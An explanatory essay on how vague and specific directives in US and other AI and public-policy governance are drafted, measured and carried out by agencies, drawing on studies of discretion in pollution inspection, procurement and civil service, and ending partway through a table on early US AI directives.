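# Vague and specific directives in AI governance, and what agencies do with them

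## What makes a directive vague or specific

Governments run their agencies largely through written instructions, such as laws, presidential orders and memoranda from a central budget office, which officials elsewhere must put into practice. All of these count as directives, whatever their legal form. The United States and the European Union both use directives to steer artificial intelligence (AI). Some name the task, the official responsible and the deadline, while others state a goal and little else.

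A vague directive states an aim and leaves the agency to decide what counts, whom it covers, what to do or by when. A specific directive settles most of those points in its text. Vagueness is often deliberate. *Unilateral Action Reconsidered* (Benn 2024), a dissertation on US presidential orders, gives a reason for each approach. The technical difficulty of modern policy is a reason to let expert staff decide, while a president who doubts an agency's politics has a reason to decide in the White House and send narrow instructions.

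### From statute to contract

A US federal directive usually passes through several documents before anything changes on the ground, and each document binds different people.

Statutes rank highest. An Act of Congress can bind anyone its terms reach, including the president, agencies, companies and private citizens. Below statutes are executive orders and presidential memoranda, in which the president instructs the executive branch. Presidents draw this power from the Constitution or from statutes, and they usually cite the source. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, signed in June 2026, cites two sections of the US Code as authority for its cybersecurity rules on national security systems. These orders bind officials but do not by themselves bind software companies, and they commonly end with a clause denying anyone a right to enforce them against the government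 in court. An official who neglects one is more likely to be held to account by the president, and perhaps Congress, than by a judge.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, often issues memoranda that turn laws and executive orders into working instructions, with definitions and reporting dates. These memoranda bind the agencies they are addressed to. Each agency then writes guidance for its own staff. Guidance can govern what employees do, but to bind outsiders an agency generally needs a regulation, which must be authorized by a statute and normally goes through public comment first.

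At the lowest level, an instruction is applied to a particular firm or system. A president's order to officials can govern a private business through a contract, which binds the company that signs it. Where a statute or regulation already binds the business, an official can apply it through an inspection, deciding whether a particular product complies on the day. The National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) describes an example of the contract route, a June memorandum that applies to federal agencies that own or operate national security systems and, through them, to contractors who run such systems on an agency's behalf.

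Some directives skip steps. President Reagan's 1986 order on drug tests for federal employees, which *Participatory unilateralism* (Benn, 2025) traces, involved no contractor. The order rested on a drug law of the same year. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, wrote regulations to carry out the order, and the health department then added scientific and technical guidelines.

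Detail can be added at any of these steps, so a text that is vague at the top may be exact by the time it reaches the people who must obey it. In 2014 President Obama's executive order set a minimum wage of $10.10 for federal contractors but left the Labor Department to decide whether seasonal guides and outfitters on federal land counted as contractors. The department received a request to exclude them while it was writing the regulation, and refused. President Trump later exempted them by executive order.

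### Five things a directive can leave open

The wage order shows why it is too crude to call a whole directive vague. It was exact about what employers had to pay and loose at the edges about which employers. A directive can leave open any of five points:

- **Who must act.** "The Secretary of Education" is a settled answer. "Agencies, as appropriate" is not.
- **What is covered.** This is the question about the outfitters, and in AI policy it is usually a question about which systems or models fall under the directive.
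- **What must be done.** Executive Order 12320, one of Benn's examples, directed the Secretary of Education to raise the participation of historically Black colleges in federally sponsored programmes. It set no target and no method.
- **By when.** A date, a number of days, or nothing.
- **What proves it done.** A published rule, a report to Congress or a new office leaves a trace that an outsider can look for. "Greater attention" to a problem may leave none.

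A drafter can settle the first four and still give nobody outside the agency a way to find out whether it acted.

A directive can be broad without being vague. Breadth is how many agencies, people or systems a directive reaches. President Clinton's Executive Order 12969 of 1995 covered all federal procurement, yet it specified which companies the government could buy from (those that publicly report their releases of toxic chemicals) in enough detail to leave the Environmental Protection Agency little to decide. A broad directive can also be specific in one respect and vague in another. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an order President Trump signed in September 2026 directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. The order prescribed the exact terms but left open what they cover. *Trump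 orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

A directive's specificity is also separate from its strictness, which is how much it demands and whether anyone may decline. A voluntary scheme can include an exact number, as in the part of the June 2026 executive order that lets AI developers offer the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days. A compulsory directive can be nearly empty, as when "shall prioritize" makes an action mandatory but doesn't specify what it involves.

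Lawyers use an older pair of terms, rules and standards, for part of this distinction. A rule, such as "reply within 10 days," fixes its content in advance, so its drafter has to guess which cases will come up. A standard, such as "reply within a reasonable time," leaves its content for whoever applies it to judge later, and the people subject to it may not know what it requires until then. One sentence can contain both, for instance a fixed deadline for "appropriate" action.

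### How researchers measure specificity

Political scientists who want to compare hundreds of laws need a number, and they have tried several.

The simplest measure of a directive's specificity is its length. In a 2002 book on legislatures and bureaucracies, John Huber and Charles Shipan used the length of a statute to estimate how much it limits an agency. As Benn summarises their reasoning, longer laws on the same subject contain more detailed instructions and so leave the agency less room. The method's main advantage is that anyone can count words. But some text adds length without limiting the agency, such as the statements of purpose and legal boilerplate in an executive order.

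In a 1999 book, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran defined a bill's delegation ratio as the share of its provisions that grant authority to the executive branch. Their constraint ratio is the share of 14 possible kinds of constraint, such as time limits, spending limits and reporting requirements, that the bill contains. A bill with a deadline, a spending cap, a reporting duty and no other constraints would score 3/14, or about 0.21. The constraint ratio is a finer measure than length, but most of what it counts is procedure, so a deadline raises it even if the text doesn't make clear what has to happen by then.

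Bolton and Thrower (2015) argued in *The Constraining Power of the Purse* that existing measures made it hard to capture both grants of authority and limits on it consistently over time. They instead weighed what Congress appropriates to agencies against the limits it places on the spending.

Benn had people read the documents and give each directive two scores from 1 to 4. The first, delegation, is how much authority the directive gives an agency to act. The second, discretion, is how much freedom the agency has to choose the ends and means of that action.

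| Score | Delegation | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The document defines or declares something and orders no action | Nothing for the agency to decide |
| 2 | The agency advises, reports or applies existing criteria | A narrow task, often a matter of complying or not |
| 3 | The agency takes a limited action, such as a single programme or case-by-case permits | Set tasks, with freedom in how to perform them |
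| 4 | The agency makes general policy or runs a national programme | A goal, with the means left to the agency |

Executive Order 7463 of 1936 is at the bottom of both scales because it only abolished Fort Pierce, Florida, as a customs port of entry. Executive Order 12675 of 1989, which President George H. W. Bush issued to set up the National Space Council, is at the top. It scores 4 on each scale because it told the council to advise on space policy and coordinate its implementation, but gave almost no direction about what the policy should contain.

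Between the extremes, a directive can score high on one scale and low on the other. A memorandum by President Clinton on human subjects in classified research told agencies to write new binding rules and specified what the rules should contain, so it scores high on delegation and low on discretion. The order that created the Arctic Research Commission scores low on delegation and high on discretion, because the commission could recommend almost any national Arctic policy but could enact none. Discretion is the closer measure of vagueness. A reader who looked only at delegation would mistake the Clinton memorandum for a loose grant of power.

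The dataset covers 1,641 US presidential directives issued between 1936 and 2021. Benn and four trained assistants began with 4,036 documents and set aside 2,395, mostly because they were ceremonial, private or purely administrative. Others ordered an agency to carry out a plan but did not include the plan's text. The raters could not assess these because the limits on the agency were in another document. Any method that judges an agency's freedom from a single text has this weakness.

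Across the scored documents, the two scales have a correlation of 0.81, but this falls to 0.06 without the many minor documents that score 1 on both. Presidents who delegate a lot of authority do not, on the whole, attach tighter instructions to it. Who drafts the order seems to matter. In a set of more than 500 executive orders, those developed by agencies granted narrower discretion than those developed by White House staff. Benn has also used the scores to show that Congress holds more hearings on orders that score higher on either scale.

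Scores for delegation and discretion depend on how raters read a text, and even careful raters with a codebook will sometimes differ by a point about how much room it leaves. In a test on 185 documents, all five raters gave the identical score only about half the time (53% for delegation, 47% for discretion), though most disagreements were small. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.77 for delegation and 0.80 for discretion, which is respectable for work of this kind.

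The methods differ more over deadlines. Epstein and O'Halloran count a time limit as a constraint like any other, while Benn's codebook does not count it. President Obama's Executive Order 13548, on recruiting federal employees with disabilities, scored 4 on discretion despite its timelines and reporting duties, because each agency could design whatever programme it liked. Both choices are defensible because the methods measure different items on the list of five. Epstein and O'Halloran's method covers "by when" and some of "what proves it done", and Benn's covers "what must be done".

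### A worked example: Section 2 of the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's purpose as hardening federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and working with the private sector on AI security. Each of the six clauses in Section 2 of the order has a deadline.

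| Clause | Who must act | What is covered | What must be done | By when | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Committee on National Security Systems | National security systems, by a statutory definition | "Prioritize" their cyber defence | 30 days | Nothing stated |
| (b) | Secretary of War | The department's information systems | "Prioritize" their cyber defence | 30 days | Nothing stated |
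| (c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | Chiefly civilian federal systems | Release binding directives and other guidance towards three listed ends | 30 days | The directives |
| (d) | Secretary of the Treasury, consulting three other officials | Software vulnerabilities | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 30 days | The clearinghouse |
| (e) | Director of OMB | Federal grant programmes | Determine whether any has money for AI vulnerability detection | 30 days | A determination, with no duty to publish it |
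| (f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | One hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists | Expand it | 60 days | Nothing stated, and no size for the expansion |

Clause (b) names the Secretary of War (whose department was until recently the Department of Defense) and the systems covered. It sets an exact deadline of 2 July, 30 days after 2 June. It requires "appropriate and expeditious action consistent with the purpose of this order", and the order describes that purpose in general terms of innovation, security and hardening systems against outside threats. A Secretary could satisfy the clause by moving a thousand staff to cyber defence or by signing a memo that calls it a priority, so it is difficult to describe what would count as failure. Prioritising does not happen on a particular day, so the deadline has no specific act to apply to, and the clause requires no report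 that would show outsiders what the Secretary did. The clause settles three of the five points (who, what is covered and by when) but leaves out the two that would let anyone check compliance.

Clause (d) has the same 30-day deadline and requires a clearinghouse to be set up by then. The clearinghouse must coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones it finds, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. Whether it exists is a yes-or-no question. On 14 July the administration announced one, and the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) traces it to the June order by number. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's client alert, ties it to Section 2(d). The announcement came twelve days after the deadline. The body may have begun work earlier, but a member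 of the public can at least calculate the gap and ask about it, which clause (b) does not allow.

Even clause (d) is less specific than it seems. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that the White House cyber director did not specify which AI developers were taking part. The order had left that open by making their collaboration voluntary. Another law firm's note, McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, found it unclear how the system would work and who could use it. Readers can use the order to check whether a clearinghouse was created, but it contains no test of whether the clearinghouse is any good, such as a number of flaws repaired or a time limit for patching them.

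The three measures give different results for these two clauses. By length, clause (d) looks far more constraining, with 86 words to clause (b)'s 37, although about thirty of the extra words only list officials. By the Epstein and O'Halloran method, the two are nearly indistinguishable on timing, since each has a time limit. Under Benn's codebook, clause (b) would probably score 4 for discretion, because it gives a goal and leaves the means to the department, and clause (d) would probably score 3, because it sets the tasks and leaves the manner open. These clause scores are only an illustration, because Benn scores whole documents and would give Executive Order 14409 a single discretion score covering both clauses.

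## What research on public agencies found about rules and discretion

A Secretary ordered to "prioritize" cyber defence may do a great deal or nothing. No one can tell from the text alone which is more likely, so economists and political scientists have studied what officials do when they have discretion. The best evidence comes from studies of pollution inspections, office supplies and half-built public works.

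### Why drafters leave gaps

Lawmakers sometimes have to write a directive without knowing what it should require, and the US Clean Air Act of 1970 shows two opposite ways of doing so. For pollution in the general air, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits "requisite to protect the public health", with a margin of safety, and gave no numbers. For new cars, it required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by the 1975 model year. Nobody knew whether carmakers could do this, and they missed the deadline. The agency granted a delay, Congress granted more, and the full cut reached new cars only around 1980. The target still had an effect, since carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to most new American cars in 1975. The vague standard has also lasted, and in 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that its wording was so loose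 that Congress had given away its power to make law.

Vague wording also makes a bill easier to pass. Legislators who would split over a number can all support the word "reasonable", and each can give constituents a different account of what it means. The dispute then moves to the agency, as it did when the Labor Department had to decide whether the contractor minimum wage covered seasonal guides and outfitters.

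Congress may also give an agency discretion because it trusts the agency's expertise, a choice political scientists model as a kind of bet. In an invented example, Congress wants a result of zero, but conditions nobody can foresee will push it 10 points up or down, with equal odds. If Congress fixes the policy in advance, the result misses by 10. If Congress lets an agency decide once the conditions are visible, the agency can cancel the push. Even if the agency prefers a result of 4, Congress misses by only 4. Discretion gives Congress a better result as long as the agency's bias is smaller than the uncertainty it removes.

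If the agency sometimes misreads the conditions and corrects in the wrong direction, each mistake leaves the result 24 or 16 points off, depending on which way the conditions pushed, for an average of 20. An agency that misreads a quarter of its cases misses by 8 points on average, which is still better than the 10 points for a fixed policy. One that misreads 40% misses by 10.4, so Congress would have done better to fix the policy. The agency and the fixed policy do equally well when the agency misreads 37.5% of its cases, or 50% if it has no bias.

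Legislators seem to care about bias. In their 1999 book, Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gives the executive branch less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. The role of expertise is harder to see in the data, but Benn's finding that agency-drafted orders grant narrower discretion may be a hint. The difference persists after allowing for the importance of the order and the amount of authority it grants, and it does not seem to depend on the president's party. Perhaps agency staff know enough to fill in details that White House staff would have to leave blank. Or perhaps agencies write down what they already planned to do so that nobody can later ask them for something else. The scores can't show which explanation is right.

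Foreign policy doesn't fit the trust explanation well. Presidents have the most discretion there, but Benn found that their executive orders give agencies less discretion on foreign policy than on domestic policy.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of a standard

Legal economists treat the choice between rules and standards partly as a comparison of effort. Somebody has to work out what a law requires in a given situation. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared doing that work in advance, with a rule, and doing it later, with a standard. The work takes effort either way, so the comparison depends on how often someone has to repeat it.

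Suppose a central office can either spend 1,000 hours studying a problem and writing an exact rule, or spend almost no time writing a sentence that contains the word "appropriate". If it chooses the sentence, each agency that receives it will spend 40 hours deciding what it means. These numbers are invented.

| Agencies that must comply | Hours for the rule | Hours for the standard | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
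| 10 | 1,000 | 400 | Standard |
| 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 200 | 1,000 | 8,000 | Rule |

The same logic applies when one agency faces the same question repeatedly. A rule suits common situations and a standard suits rare or varied ones, because someone drafting a rule for those would spend most of the 1,000 hours on cases that never come up.

The table slightly understates the hours a rule takes, because it leaves out the time agencies spend reading it. If reading takes 5 hours each, the rule takes 1,050 hours for 10 agencies and 2,000 for 200, and the break-even point rises to about 29 agencies. Precedent changes the totals far more. If the first agency to interpret the standard publishes its reasoning and the other 199 copy it at 5 hours each, the standard takes 1,035 hours, about half as many as the rule. But the first agency's answer may fit the others badly, because it spent 40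 hours on its own case rather than the 1,000 hours it takes to write a rule for all of them.

Kaplow also argues that people can learn what a published rule requires more easily than they can predict how somebody will later interpret a standard, so they are more likely to comply with the rule. An agency that can't spare 40 hours to work out what a standard requires will guess. However, the drafter of a rule has to decide before seeing the cases, so the rule covers some that the drafter would have exempted and misses others that the drafter would have included.

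Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule can be one line or a hundred pages of exceptions, and a standard can be the word "reasonable" or a list of twelve factors to weigh. Measuring specificity by counting words confuses the two.

The arithmetic depends on the agency spending its 40 hours honestly. But an agency often has to obey the standard it is interpreting, and it knows its own compliance costs far better than the central office does. If it chooses the cheapest reading, an outsider will struggle to show that it reasoned badly. A rule removes that choice, so it can be worth having even when it covers only 10 agencies.

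### Ambiguity and conflict

Cost is not the only factor, because agencies also disagree with their instructions. In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), Matland tried to reconcile two camps of researchers. One studied policy from the top down, asking whether local offices did what the centre ordered. The other studied it from the bottom up, asking what local staff were doing and why. Matland argued that each camp was right about some policies, depending on how ambiguous the policy was and how much people fought over it.

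| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Administrative implementation: resources decide the outcome | Political implementation: power decides the outcome |
| **High ambiguity** | Experimental implementation: local conditions decide the outcome | Symbolic implementation: the strength of local coalitions decides the outcome |

Clear, uncontroversial policies, such as a vaccination campaign that everyone wants, should go roughly to plan wherever the money and staff exist, with similar results at each site. When a policy is clear but bitterly contested, some offices will refuse or stall, and the outcome depends on whether the centre can force them to comply or buy their cooperation. When a policy is vague but largely uncontested, what each site does depends on who works there and what resources they have. The centre can learn a lot from this variation if somebody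 collects the results, but little otherwise. When a policy is both vague and contested, whoever is best organised locally decides how it is carried out. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), in *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*, applied the same distinction to Greek higher education, where ambiguity gives the people who carry out a law room to interpret it.

Matland built the table from a review of earlier case studies, so it is more a way of sorting cases than a tested theory. Its two axes, ambiguity and conflict, are not really independent, since drafters often make a text vague because people are fighting over it. When people demand clearer instructions for a contested policy and get them, the conflict can return and turn a symbolic policy into an open contest of power.

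### Inspectors in Gujarat

Experiments are rare in this field because governments seldom agree to randomise their own authority. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. It tested what happens when inspectors visit more plants but lose some of the power to choose which ones.

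J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, describes an experiment with 960 high-polluting plants in three districts. The regulator had strong legal powers, including the power to close a plant or cut off its utilities, but far too few inspectors to use them everywhere. The researchers put 481 plants in a treatment group and 479 in a comparison group. Each treatment plant got one extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 0.66 chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year on average. Those visits went to plants at random within the group. The aim was to bring treatment plants up to the legal minimum, and the number of inspections more than doubled.

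Compliance rose only slightly, a disappointing result for a regulator that had long complained of having too few inspectors. The researchers attribute this to the random visits finding fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits did. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it targeted them aggressively. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten.

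The experiment changed both the number of inspections and who chose them, so the researchers modelled the regulator's behaviour to separate the two effects. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Nobody ran a trial in which the regulator directed the extra inspections, so the result depends on how well the model describes the regulator's choice of targets.

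Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about plant pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The regulator still did much better than a lottery, because Gujarat's plants differed enormously and it could make few inspections, so even a rough idea of which plants polluted most was very useful. In terms of the earlier model, the inspectors misjudged many plants without passing the break-even point.

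Agencies can get bad information because the companies they regulate have too much discretion. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an earlier experiment by the same four researchers in the same state, studied the private auditors whom plants hired to measure their emissions. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These changes, which gave the plants less choice, made the reports more truthful and led the plants to cut their pollution.

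In their paper on the enforcement of water-quality rules, Kang and Silveira explain that an expert regulator can do better than a fixed penalty schedule, because violations differ in ways the schedule can't account for, such as how much it would cost the polluter to comply. But a regulator without the right incentives may use the same discretion to serve its own interests. Gujarat's inspectors used their discretion well on average, though nothing in the design guarantees that another state's inspectors would.

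### Buyers in Punjab

Governments often distrust the staff who make their purchases, and with some reason. In Punjab, Pakistan, when an official buys paper or toner for a public office, another official in the government's accounts office must approve the paperwork before the supplier gets paid, as a check against theft. In *The allocation of authority in organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested what such checks cost the government, in a study of about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts.

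The researchers gave some officers more autonomy, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of documents the accounts office could demand. Others could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third group got both, and a comparison group got neither. Most of what the officers bought was generic, so the researchers could compare the prices different offices paid for nearly identical things.

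Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% with no loss of quality. The bonuses did little on average because their effect depended on the type of monitor. They worked where monitors approved purchases promptly, and autonomy added little there. Autonomy saved the most money under monitors who tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year.

Bandiera and colleagues conclude that taking discretion away from a buyer gives it to whoever checks the buyer. The rules that bind the buyer give the monitor freedom, such as the power to hold up a payment by asking for one more document. A thick rulebook therefore doesn't mean that nobody has discretion.

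These findings should not be generalised too far, because the experiment covered only officers already in the job. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article for a general audience, the researchers acknowledged that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the post over time, though it might also attract better applicants for monitor jobs. They recommended combining autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase.

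Studies of larger contracts are less encouraging. Ferenc Szucs, in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a Hungarian reform that let public buyers choose which firms to invite for contracts under a certain value. Prices rose, and less productive firms won. In Italy, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, found that buyers with more discretion over public works tended to pick the same firms repeatedly, but that the results were no worse and possibly better. Buyers may pick a firm again as a favour to a friend, or because it finished the last job. Telling these apart requires data on how the work turned out, which is much harder to judge for a bridge than for a box of paper.

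### Projects and tasks in two civil services

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, looked beyond procurement. They used independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria to code by hand how much of each project the government had completed. They also surveyed management practices in the organisations responsible, covering how much autonomy staff had and how heavily managers relied on incentives and monitoring.

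Organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In an earlier version of the paper, completion rates were 18% higher in organisations one standard deviation higher on autonomy (a typical gap between an average organisation and a fairly strong one), and 14% lower in those one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring.

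These findings are correlations. A minister may give autonomy to offices that were already competent and send monitors to those that were failing, which would produce the same pattern even if autonomy had no effect. The main strength of the evidence is that engineers assessed the work, rather than the officials responsible for it.

Rasul (2017) examined whether the Nigerian pattern would hold in Ghana, and it did. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2020), in *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, surveyed Ghanaian civil servants in 45 organisations and followed more than 3,600 of their tasks through administrative records. Autonomy was again associated with more completed tasks, and incentives and monitoring with fewer. This study is also observational, so it shares the Nigerian study's weakness and can't resolve it.

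The Ghana study also examined how easy tasks were to specify beforehand and how easy it was to tell afterwards whether they had been finished. The two often go together, but an official may have no idea how to settle a dispute between two ministries and still know when it is over. Monitoring and incentives did less harm when the task was clear beforehand, and autonomy did more good when completion was clear afterwards. *A balancing act of management approaches*, the Blavatnik School of Government's commentary on the study for civil service managers, argues that clearly defining what teams should produce can raise performance, and that autonomy can help as well.

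A directive can therefore set a clear goal and still give staff discretion. Of the five points it can settle, it can specify what proves the job is done and leave the method to them.

### Vague goals, deadlines and plans

The inspectors and buyers had new authority, but their agencies kept the same goals. Gujarat's pollution limits, for example, stayed exact throughout. Evidence on the wording of goals is weaker and less favorable to vagueness.

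*Goal Ambiguity and Organizational Performance in U.S. Federal Agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) measured how vague agencies' goals were in four ways. It scored how hard an agency's mission statement was to read and how much rulemaking the agency had added to the statutes it administers, on the theory that less detailed statutes leave more to fill in. It also scored how many of the agency's performance measures were subjective or only counted activity, and how many goals the agency was pursuing. The study then compared these scores with federal employees' answers about productivity, work quality, customer service and management. Agencies with vaguer goals mostly did worse, though the mission statement's readability mattered less than the other three measures.

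Employees' opinions of their own agency are a poor measure of what it achieves. The difficulty of the work is also a confounder. Some agencies have vague goals because their work is hard to define, and such work is also hard to do well. Diplomacy, for example, would not become easier with a clearer mission statement. Still, the study covers many agencies, and its result counts against the simple idea that looser instructions free people to do better work.

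A deadline is the easiest kind of specificity to add to a directive, because the drafter doesn't need to know anything about the subject. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, examined many years of US federal rulemaking and found that agencies finished rules with a statutory deadline only modestly sooner. Agencies also skipped the usual round of public comment more often when they had a deadline to meet. An agency with too little staff can also meet one deadline by neglecting work that has none, and this neglect won't appear in the record of the rule that was finished on time.

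China's central government uses ambiguity almost as a technique. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* (2024), the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang sorts its directives by colour. Black directives state clearly what officials can do, and red ones state clearly what they can't. Grey ones are deliberately unclear about what is allowed, and local officials read them as room to experiment. The central government can later turn a grey directive black if it likes the results, or red if it doesn't.

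China's return to household farming is a good example of the sequence. In the late 1970s central policy still opposed letting families contract for output on collective land, but some villages in Anhui province did it anyway. In 1980 the central leadership accepted the practice in poor and remote areas, which let it watch harvests before endorsing the practice nationally by 1982.

Ang's evidence comes from reading documents and cases, with no comparison group of identical provinces that got clear orders, so it does not prove that vague directives produce innovation. The experiments that people remember are also the ones that worked. A grey directive leaves officials exposed, since the centre can decide afterwards that what they tried was forbidden. The mechanism also depends on a central authority that keeps watching and later rewrites the text, because otherwise the directive stays grey.

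Some directives require only a plan, which is less demanding than even a vague goal. In the 1990s, several US states ordered manufacturers that used toxic chemicals to review their processes and write a plan for reducing pollution. Most of these laws did not require firms to carry out the plan or hit any target. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in states with these laws to plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect.

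Bennear found that plants under state planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did and took more steps to reduce pollution at its source. The gains came soon after a state passed its law and then faded. One explanation is that writing the plans led engineers to notice waste that was profitable to fix, and that planning produced no further gains once they had made the easy savings.

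These plants already had to publish their toxic releases each year under a separate federal law. The planning laws set no target, but anyone, including neighbours and reporters, could look up the releases the laws were meant to reduce. The firms estimated the figures themselves, which leaves some room for manipulation. Bennear couldn't have done the study without this data, and the plans may not have worked without it either.

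When a law sets no numerical target, paperwork can take the place of results. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment without defining it precisely. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies as visible signs of compliance, whether or not these changed who got hired. Employers could cite the offices as evidence that they were complying, and the law gave sceptics much less to cite in reply.

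### When discretion helped and when it hurt

Discretion usually helps only when an agency has good information, but in Gujarat rough information was enough. The regulator knew little about its plants and still chose which ones to inspect three times better than chance, because the plants differed so much. Where cases are nearly alike, the same rough knowledge would hardly help, and a random or fixed schedule would have the advantage that bribes could not influence it.

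Aligned aims also matter, but only in comparison with whoever would otherwise hold the power. Punjab's buyers may not have been especially public-spirited, but they did better with more freedom because some of the people checking them were worse. In Hungary, buyers' discretion did worse than the alternative, which was open competition, a much stronger alternative than a slow accounts office. Any finding that autonomy works therefore also depends on the system that autonomy replaced.

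Researchers disagree most about whether discretion helps more when results are visible. The Ghana study found that autonomy helped more when people could tell afterwards whether a task was complete. In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Dan Honig used a database of more than 14,000 foreign aid projects from nine agencies and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. He argued that central control suits jobs whose results are easy to verify, such as building roads, and that field staff most need their own judgment when results are hard to measure and conditions are unpredictable.

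The two studies can both be right. When results are hard to see, head office will pick something it can count, and staff will pursue that number at the expense of the job. Honig's projects show the resulting damage. Autonomy avoids this damage, but it also removes a check that would reveal a lazy or dishonest official. The choice therefore depends on which failure is more likely in a given office, and neither study can settle that for a place it didn't cover.

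Giving officials freedom over means has a better record than giving them vague goals. In Gujarat, inspectors chose which plants to inspect but did not set the pollution limits. In Punjab, buyers chose suppliers for goods their offices needed anyway. Researchers could check the results against pollution readings in Gujarat and prices in Punjab. The evidence for vague goals is thinner and comes mostly from Ang's Chinese cases and Bennear's plans, where people could also check harvests or emissions afterwards.

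Some of that pattern arises because economists can find benefits of discretion only where they can measure outcomes. If nobody records an agency's results, economists can't tell whether it uses its discretion well or wastes it.

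## Three early US directives on AI, 2019 to 2022

Between February 2019 and December 2020, the US government issued three directives telling its own agencies what to do about AI: two executive orders from President Trump and one Act of Congress. In late 2022, three Stanford researchers went through the directives line by line and searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried out each task. For more than half of the tasks, they could not determine whether the agencies had done so.

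### What the directives asked for

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859*, dated 11 February 2019, called continued American leadership in AI "of paramount importance" and set agencies six objectives, from funding research to training workers. Some of the tasks were specific. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write a plan for federal work on technical standards, which it published that August. Others were vague, such as the requirement that agencies funding AI research budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization".

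The order also required some agencies to publish plans for regulating AI, but left open which ones. The requirement applied to "implementing agencies" that also had "regulatory authorities". The heads of a White House committee were supposed to decide which agencies were "implementing agencies", but the committee published no list. The order did not define "regulatory authorities".

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* followed on 3 December 2020 and dealt with the government's own use of AI. It set out nine principles, including that an agency's AI should be understandable. It also created the AI use case inventory, a list of AI uses that federal agencies still have to publish each year. Each agency had to list its uses, flag any that broke the principles, share the list with other agencies and publish it.

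The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Other agencies could leave out sensitive uses, research, and AI "embedded within common commercial products" such as word processors. The order took its definition of AI from a 2018 defence law, but only "as a reference point".

The AI in Government Act became law later that month as part of a large spending bill. It is the most specific of the three about who had to act and when. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had until May 2021 to send Congress a plan for a formal job category for AI specialists. By July 2022 it had to create the category and estimate how many of these specialists each agency needed. OMB had until October 2021 to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI and on preventing discrimination. Agencies had until April 2022 to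 post plans to "achieve consistency" with it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had the loosest task. It had to set up a centre to "facilitate the adoption" of AI, but the Act did not specify how much adoption would be enough.

### Counting the tasks

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) identified every task that the three texts assigned to some part of government and sorted the tasks into three types. A time-boxed task had a product or outcome and a date, such as a report due within 90 days. An open-ended task had a product but no date. An ongoing task usually had neither, as when agencies "shall consider" something. They found 46 tasks and dropped one whose deadline hadn't yet passed.

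They then searched public sources in October and November 2022. They counted late work as done and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous.

The published totals contradict each other. The text lists 11 tasks as implemented, 7 as not implemented and 26 as unclear, a total of 44. The summary table has 27% under "not implemented" and 16% under "implemented", the reverse of the text. The appendix sorts the tasks by section number, and adding them up gives 12 implemented, 7 not implemented and 26 unclear, a total of 45. So the two column headings in the summary table are swapped, and the 11 in the text should be 12. The abstract's "fewer than 40 percent" is true, but the actual figure is 27%.

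| Directive | Type of task | Done | Unclear | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
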